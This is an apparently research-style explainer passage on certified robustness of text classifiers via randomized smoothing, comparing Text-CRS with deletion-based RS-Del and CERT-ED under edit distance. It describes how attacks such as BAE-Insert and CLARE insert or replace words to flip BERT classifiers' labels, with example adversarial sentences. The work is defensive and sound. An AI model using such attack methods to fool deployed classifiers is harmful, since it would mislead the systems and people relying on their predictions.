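# Randomized smoothing for text: noise and permutation on word embeddings compared with token deletion, under edit distance

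## Smoothing, certificates and edits to text

Randomized smoothing makes a classifier's predictions provably stable under small changes to the input. A program makes many randomly altered copies of the input, an existing model classifies each one, and the most common answer becomes the prediction. If enough copies receive that answer, a theorem gives a distance within which no change to the input can alter the prediction. Researchers first developed the method for images, where a small change means a slight shift in pixel values. Text is harder because words are discrete, texts vary in length, and an adversary can add or remove words as well as replace them.

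Two kinds of methods apply smoothing to text. *Text-CRS* (Zhang, Hong et al., 2023) represents words as vectors of numbers, then adds noise to the vectors and shuffles their order. *RS-Del* (Huang, Marchant et al., 2023) instead deletes parts of the input at random. It was tested on malware files, and *CERT-ED* (Huang, Marchant et al., 2024) adapted it to text. Researchers working on the two approaches disagree about the value of the vector-based guarantees. According to *AdaptDel* (Huang, Ohrimenko et al., 2025), these guarantees typically don't cover even a single word edit. Judging this criticism requires defining what a guarantee is and which edited texts it covers.

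### Adversarial texts

A text classifier assigns a text to one of a fixed set of classes, such as positive or negative for a film review. An adversarial text is a slightly altered text that the classifier gets wrong, although a human reader would still assign it to the original class.

In *BAE*, Garg and Ramakrishnan (2020) attacked a sentiment classifier built on the language model BERT. The classifier correctly labeled "This film offers many delights and surprises" as positive. Their program inserted three words, two of them praise, to produce "This lovely film platform offers many pleasant delights and surprises", and the classifier labeled the new sentence negative.

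The attack uses only the classifier's class probabilities. It first ranks the words by importance, deleting each in turn and recording how far the probability of the correct class drops. It then inserts a blank beside the most important word, and a version of BERT trained to fill in missing words proposes candidates. A separate model filters out candidates that change the sentence's meaning too much. If any remaining candidate flips the label, the attack succeeds. Otherwise, the program keeps the candidate that most lowers the correct class's probability and moves on to the next word. This insertion-only variant, which later papers call BAE-Insert, cut the BERT classifier's accuracy from 96% to 20% on a test set of 100 short Amazon reviews.

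Li, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Contextualized Perturbation for Textual Adversarial Attack*, built an attack called CLARE that can replace a word, insert a word, or merge two neighboring words into one. One of their targets was a classifier that predicts whether one passage supports another, contradicts it or does neither. Adding the single word "unexpected" to "nothing happened" in the first passage, making it "nothing unexpected happened", changed the prediction from neither to contradiction.

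These classifiers are old and small by current standards, so the success rates are mainly of historical interest. Not every attack preserves the meaning, either. When Garg and Ramakrishnan asked people to label the sentiment of texts altered by both replacement and insertion, they were about eleven or twelve percentage points less accurate than on the originals. CLARE did better on news articles, where people agreed with the correct topic for 68% of the altered texts and 71% of the unaltered ones.

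### Why a certificate, and not only tests

Training a classifier to resist known attacks, then measuring how often they still succeed, shows only how well it resists those particular attacks. Huang and colleagues recount in the RS-Del paper that, months before a major 2018 machine-learning conference took place, attackers had defeated six of nine defenses accepted there, and that another thirteen defenses were defeated soon after.

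A certificate makes a different kind of claim. For a classifier f, an input x and a defined set of inputs N(x), it guarantees that

f(x′) = f(x) for every x′ in N(x).

The guarantee holds however the adversary finds x′, even if the method has not been invented yet. It covers only the stability of a prediction, so a wrong prediction can be certified. It is also conservative, in that when the procedure fails to certify an input, an adversarial text may or may not exist.

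Checking every member of the set is feasible only for the smallest sets. With a vocabulary of 50,265 tokens, the figure Huang and colleagues use in CERT-ED, there are roughly 15 quadrillion distinct ways to insert three words into the seven-word film sentence above. A usable certificate therefore has to follow from a proof that needs only a few thousand runs of the model.

### The procedure, step by step

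A smoothed classifier runs a model, called the base classifier, on randomly altered copies of the input and returns the most common class. The random procedure that alters the input is the smoothing mechanism. For a given input, p_A is the probability that the base classifier assigns a random copy to the most common class, and p_B is the same probability for the runner-up.

Nobody can compute p_A exactly for a neural network of realistic size, so the procedure has to estimate it by drawing copies at random, a technique known as Monte Carlo sampling. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, set out the version that most later work follows:

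1. Make a small batch of altered copies (they used 100), run the base classifier on each, and note which class wins.
2. Make a fresh and much larger batch (they used 100,000) and count the votes for that class.
3. Convert the count into a lower confidence bound on p_A, meaning a value that p_A exceeds except with some small chosen probability α.
4. If the bound is above one half, put it into the theorem that belongs to the smoothing mechanism and read off the certified radius. Otherwise abstain.

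The second batch has to be fresh because picking the winner and measuring its support on the same votes would bias the estimate of that support upward. The procedure sets p_B to one minus the lower bound on p_A, which is the most that any other class could have.

Suppose a classifier labels 3,600 of 4,000 copies of a review positive. The raw share is 0.90, but the certificate has to use the lower bound, which is about 0.892 at 95% confidence. Cohen and colleagues set α to 0.001, so at most one run in a thousand should return a radius that is too large. The CERT-ED experiments use 1,000 copies for the prediction and 4,000 for the radius, at 95% confidence, which allows such an error in up to one run in twenty. In both cases, the remaining risk comes from random sampling and doesn't depend on the attacker's skill.

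Sampling also limits what anyone can certify. If all N copies agree, the best available lower bound is α^(1/N), which approaches 1 very slowly as N grows. For 4,000 unanimous copies at 95% confidence, it is about 0.99925. No certificate from that many samples can use a higher value, even if the base classifier would answer the same way on every possible copy.

The theorem holds for any base classifier, but an ordinary model usually does badly on noisy copies because it was not trained on them. In practice, researchers therefore train the base classifier on altered inputs.

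### Why overlap gives a guarantee

The best-known theorem concerns Gaussian noise, where the mechanism adds an independent draw from a bell curve with standard deviation σ to every number in the input. Cohen and colleagues proved that the prediction then stays the same for every change whose length is less than

R = (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)).

Length here is Euclidean, meaning the square root of the sum of the squared changes. Φ⁻¹(p) is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function, the point on the bell curve with a share p of the area to its left. It is 0 at p = 0.5, about 1.28 at p = 0.9, and grows without limit as p approaches 1. In the review example, with bounds of 0.892 and 0.108, the radius is about 1.24σ. The radius also grows with the noise level, provided the base classifier can still recognize the noisier copies.

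Such a formula can exist because a small change to the input can change the vote only by a limited amount. The possible copies of x form a cloud centered on x. Moving the input a little, to x′, moves the cloud with it, but the two clouds still overlap heavily. The base classifier treats a copy in the overlap the same way whichever input it came from, so the votes at x and x′ can differ only as much as the clouds do. If class A won by a wide margin at x and the clouds have barely separated, too few copies have changed to overturn the result.

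The proof makes this exact by assuming the worst. Of all the base classifiers that would give class A a share p_A at x, which one loses the most votes when the input moves by δ? With two classes, it is the one that cuts the space in two along a flat boundary at right angles to δ. For that classifier the share of class A after the move is

Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − ‖δ‖/σ),

where ‖δ‖ is the length of the move. Starting from 0.9, a move of one σ brings the share down to about 0.61, and a move of 1.28σ brings it to one half, where the guarantee ends. Since even the worst base classifier keeps its majority inside that distance, the real one does too.

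Cohen and colleagues also proved that this radius is the largest that can be guaranteed from p_A and p_B alone. For any larger perturbation, the smoothed prediction changes for some base classifier with the same p_A and p_B. A larger guarantee would need a different mechanism or more knowledge of the base classifier.

As Huang and colleagues point out in RS-Del, the overlap argument only requires the mechanism to produce statistically similar copies of inputs that are close together. The mechanism doesn't have to imitate the attack, so one that only deletes words can protect against inserted ones. The choice of distance also matters a great deal, because the guarantee covers inputs that are close by the measure used in the proof, which may not be the measure the adversary cares about.

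### How text reaches a model

Gaussian noise cannot be added directly to words because words are not numbers. Text models represent words internally as numerical vectors, called embeddings, and the vector-based methods apply their noise to these.

The text first becomes a sequence of tokens, which can be words, word fragments or, in a malware file, bytes. The text experiments in CERT-ED count an adversary's edits in words separated by spaces, whatever units the model uses. In the setup of Zhang and colleagues, a text of m words then has to fit an array of fixed length n. If m is smaller than n, the program adds n − m filler entries, called padding, to the end. If m is larger, it drops the words past position n. Finally, an embedding layer replaces each entry with a vector of d numbers, called its embedding, which the model has learned so that words used in similar ways tend to have similar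 vectors. The classifier receives an array with n rows and d columns.

Two arrays of this kind have a Euclidean distance between them, so the Gaussian theorem applies directly. But this distance compares the arrays row by row, so it depends on each word's position. Most points near a given array also correspond to no text, because only a finite number of vectors belong to words.

### Hamming distance and edit distance

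Hamming distance, the simplest way to compare two token sequences, also depends on position. It is the number of positions at which two sequences of equal length differ. Levenshtein distance is the smallest number of single-token insertions, deletions and substitutions that turn one sequence into the other. "Edit distance" usually means Levenshtein distance, although some authors allow only some of these operations.

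Take the sentence "this film offers delights", in an array of length n = 6, and insert "truly" at the front:

| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | this | film | offers | delights | padding | padding |
| Edited | truly | this | film | offers | delights | padding |

The edit distance is 1, for the single insertion. The Hamming distance between the two padded arrays is 5, because the insertion moves every original word one place to the right and only the last filler entry still matches. In general, inserting a word at the front of an m-word text changes m + 1 positions if the array has room and no word occurs twice in a row, so one edit to a 200-word review can change 201 rows. Without padding, the Hamming distance is undefined because one text has four words and the other has five.

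The two measures agree for a single substitution, which is one edit and changes one position. They differ when words shift, even if the length stays the same. Dropping "this" from the front of the four-word sentence and adding "truly" at the end takes two edits but changes all four positions.

### Coverage

The edit distance ball of radius r around a text is the set of all texts within r edits of it. A certificate covers r edits if its guaranteed set contains the whole ball. Containing nearly all of it is not enough, because an adversary can choose one of the texts left out.

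For the seven-word film sentence and a vocabulary of 50,265 tokens, the ball of radius 1 has 753,969 members: the sentence itself, 7 deletions, 351,848 substitutions and 402,113 insertions. A certificate that held for all of them except the texts with a new word at the front would still be true of the texts it included, and a defender might find some use for it. But it would not guarantee robustness against one arbitrary edit, so its covered radius would be zero. Huang and colleagues apply this standard in CERT-ED and call such a certificate vacuous.

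The standard depends on the threat model, the set of changes that the adversary is assumed able to make. If the adversary can only substitute words, the ball contains only substitutions, and a certificate that ignores insertions may cover it completely. A certificate that covers the ball is easy to use. CERT-ED gives the example of a spam email with a certified radius of 3. CLARE had inserted two words into it to fool an unprotected model. Two insertions are within the radius, so the smoothed classifier's prediction cannot have changed, whichever words CLARE chose and wherever it put them.

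### Attacks that insert words

Most early work on certified text classification assumed an adversary who only substitutes words. This assumption fitted the best-known attacks of the time, such as TextFooler (Jin, Jin and colleagues, *Is BERT Really Robust?*, 2019), which replaces words with synonyms. Substitution leaves the number of words unchanged, so a guarantee in Hamming distance suits these attacks. RanMASK, a smoothing method that hides random words behind a mask symbol, gives such a guarantee.

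BAE-Insert and CLARE's insertions produce longer texts. A set defined by substitutions contains only texts of the original length, so it excludes these attacks at any radius. Counting padding as ordinary positions does not solve the problem. The attack on the film sentence needed only three insertions, but when the two versions are compared position by position in a padded array, they differ in nine of the first ten positions. A Hamming radius large enough to include this attack would also let an adversary replace all seven words of the original sentence.

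The gap matters more because evidence suggests that insertion adds to what an attacker can do by substitution. On news articles, Li and colleagues found that CLARE succeeded slightly more often with insertions alone (68.1%) than with replacements alone (66.7%), and more often still with all its operations together (79.1%). When Garg and Ramakrishnan attacked a BERT classifier of film reviews, the attack succeeded on 24.3% of the test reviews when it could choose between inserting and replacing but failed on those same reviews when it could only replace.

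## Smoothing by perturbing and permuting word embeddings

Inserting "truly" at the front of "this film offers delights" changes five of the six rows in the array, although all four original words remain. Zhang and colleagues designed Text-CRS to represent such an edit as one new word and a rearrangement. The framework separates a text's words from their order, alters both at random and computes a radius for each. It has separate smoothing mechanisms for synonym replacement, word reordering, insertion and deletion.

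### Earlier methods for substitution

*UniT* (Ye, Yin and colleagues) divides certified training methods for synonym substitution into those that give guarantees over discrete words and those that give them in a continuous vector space. SAFER (Ye, Gong and Liu, 2020) works with discrete words. It smooths by replacing words with synonyms chosen uniformly at random, and its certificate covers attacks that substitute up to a limited number of words.

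CISS, introduced by Zhao, Ma and colleagues (2022) in *Certified Robustness Against Natural Language Attacks by Causal Intervention*, maps text to vectors in a learned semantic space and smooths them with Gaussian noise. Zhang and colleagues object that the resulting radius applies only in the semantic space and doesn't translate into a radius in words.

A later method, Text-RS, also treats substitution as continuous noise. In *Random Smooth-based Certified Defense against Text Adversarial Attack*, Zhang, Yao and colleagues (2024) observe that synonyms have nearby embeddings, so swapping one for another is a small move in embedding space. They mainly want to speed up robust training, which is slow when it involves searching through combinations of discrete synonyms. Neither CISS nor Text-RS handles inserted words.

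### Order and content as separate matrices

Text-CRS writes the classifier's input as the product u·w. The array w holds n embeddings, one per row. The permutation matrix u is an n-by-n matrix of zeros except for a single 1 in each row and column. It sets the order in which the classifier reads the rows of w. For an unedited text, u leaves every row in place.

An adversary's edit changes u, w or both:

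- Substitution overwrites rows of w with the embeddings of synonyms and leaves u alone.
- Reordering changes u and leaves w alone.
- Insertion drops the last row of w, stores the new word there, and changes u so that the classifier reads this row at the place of insertion.
- Deletion overwrites the deleted word's row with padding, whose embedding is all zeros, and changes u so that the classifier reads this row last.

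The table shows the last two operations applied to the four-word sentence, with n = 6. A slot is a row of w, and a position is where the classifier reads that row.

| Slot in w | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original content | this | film | offers | delights | padding | padding |
| Content after inserting "truly" at the front | this | film | offers | delights | padding | truly |
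| Position after the insertion | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 1 |
| Content after deleting "film" | this | padding | offers | delights | padding | padding |
| Position after the deletion | 1 | 6 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |

Storing the new word at the end keeps every original word in its slot, so only one row of w changes.

The edit now has two sizes. The first is the length of the embedding change, which for the insertion is the vector for "truly" minus the padding vector it replaced. If the text already fills the array, the new word replaces the final word instead. The second is the displacement, the number of positions each row moves, summed over all rows. Inserting "truly" moves five rows by one position and one row by five, for a displacement of 10. Deleting "film" gives a displacement of 8.

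### Ranked synonyms for substitution

For substitution, the mechanism replaces words with random synonyms, choosing close ones more often. It ranks each word's synonyms by cosine similarity, which measures how closely two embeddings align in direction. The word itself has rank 0. The probability of drawing the word at rank k is proportional to e^(−kε), where ε controls how steeply the probabilities fall. Plotted on a graph, the probabilities form a staircase, which gives the distribution its name.

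In an example for the word "good", with ε = 1, Zhang and colleagues put "excellent" at rank 1 (similarity 0.788) and "admirable" at rank 4 (similarity 0.223). Under their experimental settings, a copy is about 37% as likely to contain "excellent" as to keep "good", and about 2% as likely to contain "admirable". SAFER would draw all three words with equal probability.

The certificate limits the sum of the ranks of all the substitutes. The prediction stays the same as long as this sum is at most

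RAD_S = max{ (1/2ε) · ln(p_A/p_B), −(1/ε) · ln(1 − p_A + p_B) }.

The proof depends on the fact that shifting the staircase's center by D ranks in total multiplies or divides the probability of any particular copy by at most e^(εD). The top class therefore keeps at least e^(−εD)·p_A, and the runner-up rises to at most e^(εD)·p_B. The first expression is the value of D at which these bounds meet. The second comes from applying the same factor to the votes that the top class did not win, and it often gives a better result.

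With the bounds of 0.892 and 0.108 from the earlier review example, the radius is about 1.53/ε. The experiments set ε to 5 divided by the number of synonyms, so the radius is about 15 for a list of 50 synonyms. Within that radius, an adversary could replace five words with their third-closest synonyms, or one word with its fifteenth-closest. Allowing every word in a 50-word text to be replaced with any of its four closest synonyms would require a radius of 200.

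The proof assumes that the original word and its substitute are on the same ranked list of synonyms. But if "excellent" replaces "good", the classifier receives only "excellent" and would have to rank synonyms starting from that word. The resulting probabilities may not be a shifted copy of those for "good", and the formula strictly applies only when they are.

### Group shuffling for reordering

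For reordering, the mechanism divides the rows at random into groups of equal length and shuffles each group. If each group has 2λ rows, the prediction stays the same for every reordering with a displacement of at most

RAD_R = λ(p_A − p_B).

This radius cannot exceed λ. With 256 rows in a single group and the same bounds of 0.892 and 0.108, the radius is about 100. Swapping two neighboring words has a displacement of 2, so the radius covers swaps of 50 separate pairs of neighbors.

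To prove this, Zhang and colleagues treat each row's position as a number and add uniform noise between −λ and λ to it. Moving the row by one position shifts this window of width 2λ by one unit, which replaces a share 1/(2λ) of the possible outcomes. Each class's share of the vote can therefore change by at most 1/(2λ) per unit of displacement. In the worst case, the top class loses this much while the runner-up gains it, so the lead p_A − p_B shrinks by 1/λ per unit and reaches zero after λ(p_A − p_B) units.

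The argument assumes that each row moves independently, but in an actual shuffle no two rows can land in the same position.

### Gaussian noise for insertion

An adversary can insert any word, so a ranked list of synonyms is of little use against insertion. Instead, the mechanism shuffles the whole array and adds Gaussian noise to all n × d numbers. The certificate requires the displacement to be less than RAD_R and the Euclidean length of the embedding change to be less than RAD_I, which is the Gaussian radius of Cohen and colleagues applied to the array as a whole. If the adversary inserts several words, the length combines all their differences. Even if all 100,000 copies agree, RAD_I is only about 3.8σ at the confidence level of these experiments.

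An insertion changes order and content together, and two separate guarantees don't automatically combine. A classifier could withstand each change alone and still fail when both occur. Zhang and colleagues rule this out in their Theorem 4, on the assumption that the shuffle makes every order of the n rows equally likely. The proof has two steps:

1. By the embedding guarantee, changing the content within its radius leaves the prediction the same while the order stays fixed.
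2. After a full shuffle, copies made from one starting order have the same distribution as copies made from any other. Changing the starting order therefore can't affect the prediction either.

The second step holds for any displacement, so its guarantee extends beyond the displacement radius. It fails if the mechanism shuffles only within smaller groups, because the copies then retain some information about the original order. The insertion and deletion mechanisms therefore always shuffle the full array.

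For a full shuffle, Zhang and colleagues set λ = n when presenting the theorems for insertion and deletion, but 2λ = n in the noise settings for their experiments. *TextCRS*, the code released with the paper, lists shuffle lengths of 64, 128 and 256 as values of 2λ. These correspond to the paper's settings of n/4, n/2 and n, so n is 256 and λ is at most 128.

The smaller value also fits the proof, because a fully shuffled row lands in each position with probability 1/n, which equals 1/(2λ) only if λ = n/2. This value halves the largest displacement that the formula can certify, from 256 to 128.

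### Random padding for deletion

For deletion, the mechanism replaces each word's embedding with padding with probability p, independently of the others, and shuffles the whole array. It never turns padding back into a word. As with insertion, one condition limits the displacement. The other limits the number of deleted words, and Theorem 5 defines its radius as the largest δ for which

C(z_max, δ) ≤ p_A/p_B.

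C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b of a items. The theorem defines z_max as the largest number of padded words whose probability under the mechanism is at most p_B. For a text of ordinary length, z_max is n, because the mechanism rarely replaces every word.

Taken literally, this formula doesn't work. As δ grows, C(n, δ) rises to a peak near δ = n/2 and then falls back to 1 at δ = n. Since p_A/p_B is at least 1, δ = n always satisfies the condition, so the formula would allow the adversary to delete the entire text.

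The proof suggests a different reading. In it, Zhang and colleagues fix a number of deletions δ and derive p_A ≥ C(z_max, δ)·p_B as the condition for that number alone. Their theorem also states robustness for every smaller number of deletions, so the radius should be the largest δ for which the condition holds at every number from 1 to δ. This reading is consistent with their remark that the radius is large when the text has few words.

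Under this reading, the condition is hard to meet. In an array of 256 words, certifying against one deletion requires p_A to be at least 256 times p_B, which means a p_A of about 0.996. Certifying against two deletions requires a ratio of 32,640, but even 100,000 unanimous copies support a ratio of only about 14,500 at the confidence level of these experiments.

The same unanimous vote would meet the condition for more deletions in a shorter text, because replacing padding with padding changes nothing and only real words need to be counted. It would meet the condition for three deletions from a text of 43 words, two from a text of 81 and one from a text of 215, which are the average lengths in the three test sets. The limit on displacement still applies.

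### Training with noisy embeddings

Strong Gaussian noise distorts the embeddings so much that training can fail altogether. Zhang and colleagues developed three remedies, which they used only for the insertion mechanism:

- They center the noise in each dimension on the average value of the embeddings in that dimension instead of on zero.
- For their smaller classifier, they add a two-layer network that tries to reconstruct the clean embeddings from the noisy ones.
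- For BERT, they train first with weak noise (σ = 0.1) and continue from that model with strong noise.

The first two together raised the smaller classifier's average accuracy on unaltered texts from 79.2% to 84.1%. The third, the intermediate step, raised BERT's accuracy on film reviews at σ = 1.5 to 84%, compared with 50%, no better than guessing, when BERT was trained directly with that much noise.

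### Certified accuracy by operation

The experiments, published in 2023, used three English datasets. AG News contains news articles on four topics, Amazon contains positive and negative product reviews, and IMDB contains positive and negative film reviews. One base classifier was an LSTM, a network that reads a text word by word, with 300-dimensional embeddings from GloVe, a fixed table of word vectors. The other was BERT, with 768-dimensional embeddings. The embedding layers of both stayed frozen during training.

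Zhang and colleagues certified 500 test texts from each collection, with the same 100,000 copies and 99.9% confidence as Cohen and colleagues. They ran every mechanism at three noise levels. Substitution used lists of 50, 100 or 250 synonyms, and reordering used groups of a quarter, half or all of the array. For insertion, σ was 0.1, 0.2 or 0.3 with the LSTM and 0.5, 1.0 or 1.5 with BERT. For deletion, the probability of padding a word was 0.3, 0.5 or 0.7.

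The table gives the best certified accuracy across the three noise levels, next to the accuracy of an ordinary classifier without smoothing.

| Data and model | Ordinary accuracy | Substitution | Reordering | Insertion | Deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG News, LSTM | 91.8% | 88.8% | 92.4% | 88.6% | 91.2% |
| AG News, BERT | 93.7% | 92.8% | 95.6% | 93.6% | 94.6% |
| Amazon, LSTM | 89.8% | 83.6% | 88.4% | 85.2% | 88.8% |
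| Amazon, BERT | 94.4% | 93.6% | 94.8% | 94.4% | 93.8% |
| IMDB, LSTM | 86.2% | 84.0% | 88.8% | 82.2% | 86.0% |
| IMDB, BERT | 91.5% | 89.6% | 92.4% | 90.8% | 91.4% |

The average over all 24 combinations is 90.2%, about one percentage point below the ordinary classifiers. But a correct prediction counts as certified even if its radius is close to zero, because the procedure returns a radius whenever the lower bound on p_A is above one half. The table therefore shows how well the classifiers handle their own noise, but gives little information about how much of the text an adversary may change.

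Some certified accuracies are higher than the ordinary accuracy, although smoothing does not usually improve accuracy. Chance may explain part of the difference, since an accuracy near 95% measured on 500 texts has a standard error of about one percentage point.

Noise affected the operations very differently. On IMDB with the LSTM, certified accuracy for insertion fell from 82.2% at the lowest noise level to 71.4% at the highest. With BERT on the same reviews, certified accuracy for reordering was 92.2%, 92.4% and 91.8%, so even a full shuffle barely reduced it. This suggests that these tasks depend much more on which words a text contains than on their order.

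For substitution, Text-CRS had higher certified accuracy than SAFER in 17 of 18 settings and than CISS in eight of nine, although Zhang and colleagues write that it did in all of them. SAFER was ahead by 0.2 points on Amazon with the LSTM at low noise, and CISS by 5.2 points on IMDB at high noise. The comparison is also inexact, because SAFER's certificate limits the number of substituted words, while the one from Text-CRS limits the sum of their ranks.

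### How far an insertion radius reaches

Certified accuracy falls as the required radius grows and eventually drops abruptly to zero. To show what an insertion radius means in practice, Zhang and colleagues measured the distance from each of 65,713 words to its nearest neighbors in embedding space.

The radius usually covered less than half of the possible insertions, even when they were drawn only from near neighbors. With GloVe embeddings, a radius of 0.2 covered about 7% of insertions drawn from the three closest words. With BERT embeddings, a radius of 2 covered about 53% of those drawn from the five closest words, but only about 11% of those drawn from the 50 closest.

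These distances also differ from the one in the insertion theorem. In that theorem, the new word replaces the last row of the array, which is usually padding rather than a similar word. In CERT-ED, Huang and colleagues call the resulting edit distance certificates vacuous for texts of more than two words.

### Certified accuracy against attacks

Zhang and colleagues also tested Text-CRS on texts altered by five attacks. TextFooler and BAE-Insert are the substitution and insertion attacks described earlier. WordReorder shuffles several consecutive words, SynonymInsert adds synonyms of words already in the text, and InputReduction removes the least important words one at a time. GPT-3.5 rated about 73% of the altered texts as similar in meaning to the originals.

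In these tests, "certified accuracy" is measured on texts already altered by an attack, which readers may not expect. The researchers ran each attack on an ordinary classifier, kept texts that fooled it, and ran the certification procedure on 500 of them, with 20,000 copies of each. In the instructions published with their code, Zhang and colleagues also pass the adversarial texts to the certification script.

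A success therefore means that the smoothed classifier labels the altered text correctly and has some positive radius around that text, whether or not the certificate for the original text covered the attack. The attacks were also aimed at the ordinary classifier, so the results don't show how well Text-CRS withstands attacks aimed at the smoothed one.

The table shows results averaged over the datasets and models. The first column of figures is for the Text-CRS mechanism that matches the attack, and the second is for the insertion mechanism against every attack. SAFER has no certificate for the last four attacks, so its figures there count all correct answers.

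| Attack | Operation | Matching mechanism | Insertion mechanism | SAFER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | Substitution | 88.0% | 78.1% | 86.5% |
| WordReorder | Reordering | 86.9% | 86.2% | 80.0% |
| SynonymInsert | Insertion | 79.3% | 79.3% | 71.8% |
| BAE-Insert | Insertion | 77.1% | 77.1% | 75.7% |
| InputReduction | Deletion | 77.1% | 69.9% | 66.8% |

Zhang and colleagues report an average of 81.7% for the matching mechanisms, 64 percentage points above SAFER. Most of that advantage comes from scoring SAFER as zero on the four attacks for which it offers no certificate. If SAFER's correct answers on those attacks are counted, the advantage shrinks to 5.5 points. This second comparison somewhat disadvantages Text-CRS, because its answers count only if they are both correct and certified.

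The insertion mechanism can handle all four operations because each one changes order, content or both. It averages 78.1% across the five attacks, so a defender who doesn't know which attack to expect loses 3.6 points. Most of that loss comes from TextFooler and InputReduction.

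## Smoothing by deleting tokens

Text-CRS must track each word's position because its classifier takes a fixed-length array as input. RS-Del avoids this by deleting tokens at random directly from the sequence and closing the gaps. It adds no padding or noise, and a single radius covers substitutions, insertions and deletions together. CERT-ED keeps this mechanism and improves the certificate for tasks with more than two classes. AdaptDel varies the share of deleted tokens with the length of the text.

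### The mechanism

The only setting is the deletion rate p_del, the probability with which the mechanism removes each token. For text, the procedure works like this:

1. Split the text at the spaces into words.
2. Delete each word with probability p_del, independently of the others.
3. Join the remaining words in their original order and pass the result to the base classifier, whose own tokenizer may split them further.
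4. Repeat with fresh random choices and count the votes for each class.

The CERT-ED experiments use deletion rates of 80%, 90% and 95%, and the malware experiments go up to 99.9%. At 90%, a 200-word review shrinks to about 20 scattered words on average. Huang and colleagues train the base classifier on such fragments. Each vote also takes less computation because the inputs are shorter.

A copy can be any subsequence of the text, including the full text and the empty one. The sentence "this film offers delights" has 16 possible copies. At a deletion rate of 90%, the empty copy has a probability of 0.656, so this mechanism suits long texts much better than short ones.

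### Why deletion protects against other edits

Deleting tokens can protect against insertions and substitutions because it often reduces two similar texts to the same fragment. A smoothing guarantee depends on this overlap.

Suppose the adversary inserts "truly" at the front of "this film offers delights", and the deletion rate is 90%. The mechanism deletes "truly" from 90% of the copies, leaving random shortenings of the original sentence with the same probabilities as before the edit. Even if the classifier assigns all the other copies to other classes, the top class's share can't fall below 0.9·p_A. This holds wherever the adversary inserts the word, because the mechanism doesn't use positions.

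Suppose the adversary replaces "delights" with "little". Eight of the 16 possible copies lack the last word, and these eight are the same for both sentences. Each sentence produces one of them with probability 0.9, so the vote shares can differ by at most 0.1.

Suppose the adversary deletes "this". The mechanism also deletes "this" in 90% of the original sentence's copies, and those copies have the same distribution as copies of the shorter sentence. The other 10% contribute at most 0.1 to the top class's vote share p_A, so its share for the shorter sentence is at least (p_A − 0.1)/0.9.

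Each additional edit shrinks the overlap by the same factor. If six words are inserted, the mechanism removes all of them with probability 0.9⁶, or about 0.53.

Texts of different lengths can only produce the same randomized copy if the mechanism changes their length. Huang and colleagues point out in the AdaptDel paper that deletion alone is enough to create this overlap. A mechanism that also inserted or substituted random words could create it too.

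### The common-subsequence bound

An adversary can mix insertions, deletions and substitutions, so the proof needs a general measure of what two texts share. Huang and colleagues use the longest common subsequence, which is the longest sequence that deletions alone can produce from both texts. For "this film offers delights" and "truly this film delights", that sequence is "this film delights".

Let the original text have m words, the edited text m′ words, and their longest common subsequence ℓ words. Write p for the deletion rate, and call each choice of which words to keep a deletion pattern. A pattern that keeps k of the original's m words has probability p^(m−k)·(1−p)^k. The proof then takes four steps:

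1. Match the patterns. Every pattern that keeps only words from the common subsequence has a partner in the other text that produces the same copy. If the copy has k words, its pattern has probability p^(m−k)·(1−p)^k in the original and p^(m′−k)·(1−p)^k in the edited text. The ratio between them is p^(m′−m) for every k.
2. Measure the overlap. The mechanism uses one of these shared patterns on the original if it deletes all m − ℓ words outside the common subsequence. The probability of this is p^(m−ℓ).
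3. Assume the worst about the original. The unshared patterns have a total probability of 1 − p^(m−ℓ). Even if all of them voted for the top class, the shared patterns must have supplied the rest of its votes, which is at least p_A − 1 + p^(m−ℓ).
4. Carry these votes over to the edited text by multiplying them by the ratio from step 1, and assume that every unshared pattern of the edited text votes for another class.

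The top class's new share, p_A′, is therefore at least

p_A′ ≥ p^(m′−m) · (p_A − 1 + p^(m−ℓ)).

If the adversary makes s substitutions, i insertions and d deletions, the length changes by i − d, and s + d of the original words drop out of the common part. In terms of edits, the bound becomes

p_A′ ≥ p_del^(i−d) · (p_A − 1 + p_del^(s+d)).

Turning the four-word sentence into "truly this film delights" takes one insertion and one deletion. At a deletion rate of 90%, the bound is p_A − 1 + 0.9, so the top class's probability falls by at most 0.1.

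RS-Del and CERT-ED count the edits that turn another text into the one being classified, since an adversary may already have altered the classified text. This report counts edits in the opposite direction, so an "insertion" in their formulas is a deletion here, and vice versa. The total number of edits is the same in both directions, so the swap matters only for an adversary who can't use every operation.

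### Why the usual proof is intractable

Cohen and colleagues found the exact worst case for Gaussian noise. The standard tool for this is the Neyman-Pearson lemma from statistical testing. To find the base classifier whose vote share for the top class falls most after an edit, one ranks all possible copies by how much less likely the edit makes them. The worst classifier assigns the top class to copies in that order, starting with those whose likelihood falls most, until the class's share reaches p_A. With Gaussian noise, the ranking depends only on how far a copy lies in the direction of the change, so the worst classifier has a flat boundary.

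Under deletion, the ranking requires the probability of every possible shortened copy of the text, and a text of 200 distinct words has about 10⁶⁰ of them. Many deletion patterns can produce the same copy. For example, "the film and the plot" can be shortened to "the" by keeping either the first word or the fourth. The probability of a copy depends on the number of ways to obtain it, and an edit changes this number differently for different copies. The ranking would also differ for every edited text in the edit distance ball. Huang and colleagues therefore gave up on the exact worst case. They note that the lemma works for point clouds, which are unordered sets of points, so the difficulty comes from the order of the tokens.

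Their bound avoids the problem by counting patterns instead of texts. They describe it as loose because it ignores any extra overlap that repeated words create, but a tighter bound would often improve the guarantee very little. Suppose that every word the adversary replaces occurs only once in the text, and every replacement is new to it. A base classifier could vote for the top class on all copies that contain a replaced word, and against it on all copies that contain a replacement. The worst-case assumptions in steps 3 and 4 would then hold exactly, so no proof could derive a better guarantee from p_A alone, apart from tiny rounding effects.

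A comparison with masking also suggests that the deletion bound is close to tight. Randomized ablation, the method that RanMASK adapts to text, masks a fixed share of the words and has a provably tight certificate for substitutions. Huang and colleagues prove that the deletion bound is at least as strong at the same rate and the same p_A, because masking an exact number of words makes it slightly less likely that all the altered ones disappear together. In a 20-word text with 18 words masked, the chance that six particular words are all hidden is 0.479. Independent deletion at 90% removes all six with probability 0.531. Certifying six substitutions requires this probability to exceed one half, so deletion can certify them in this text if the classifier is confident enough, but masking can't at any level of confidence.

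### From the bound to a certified radius

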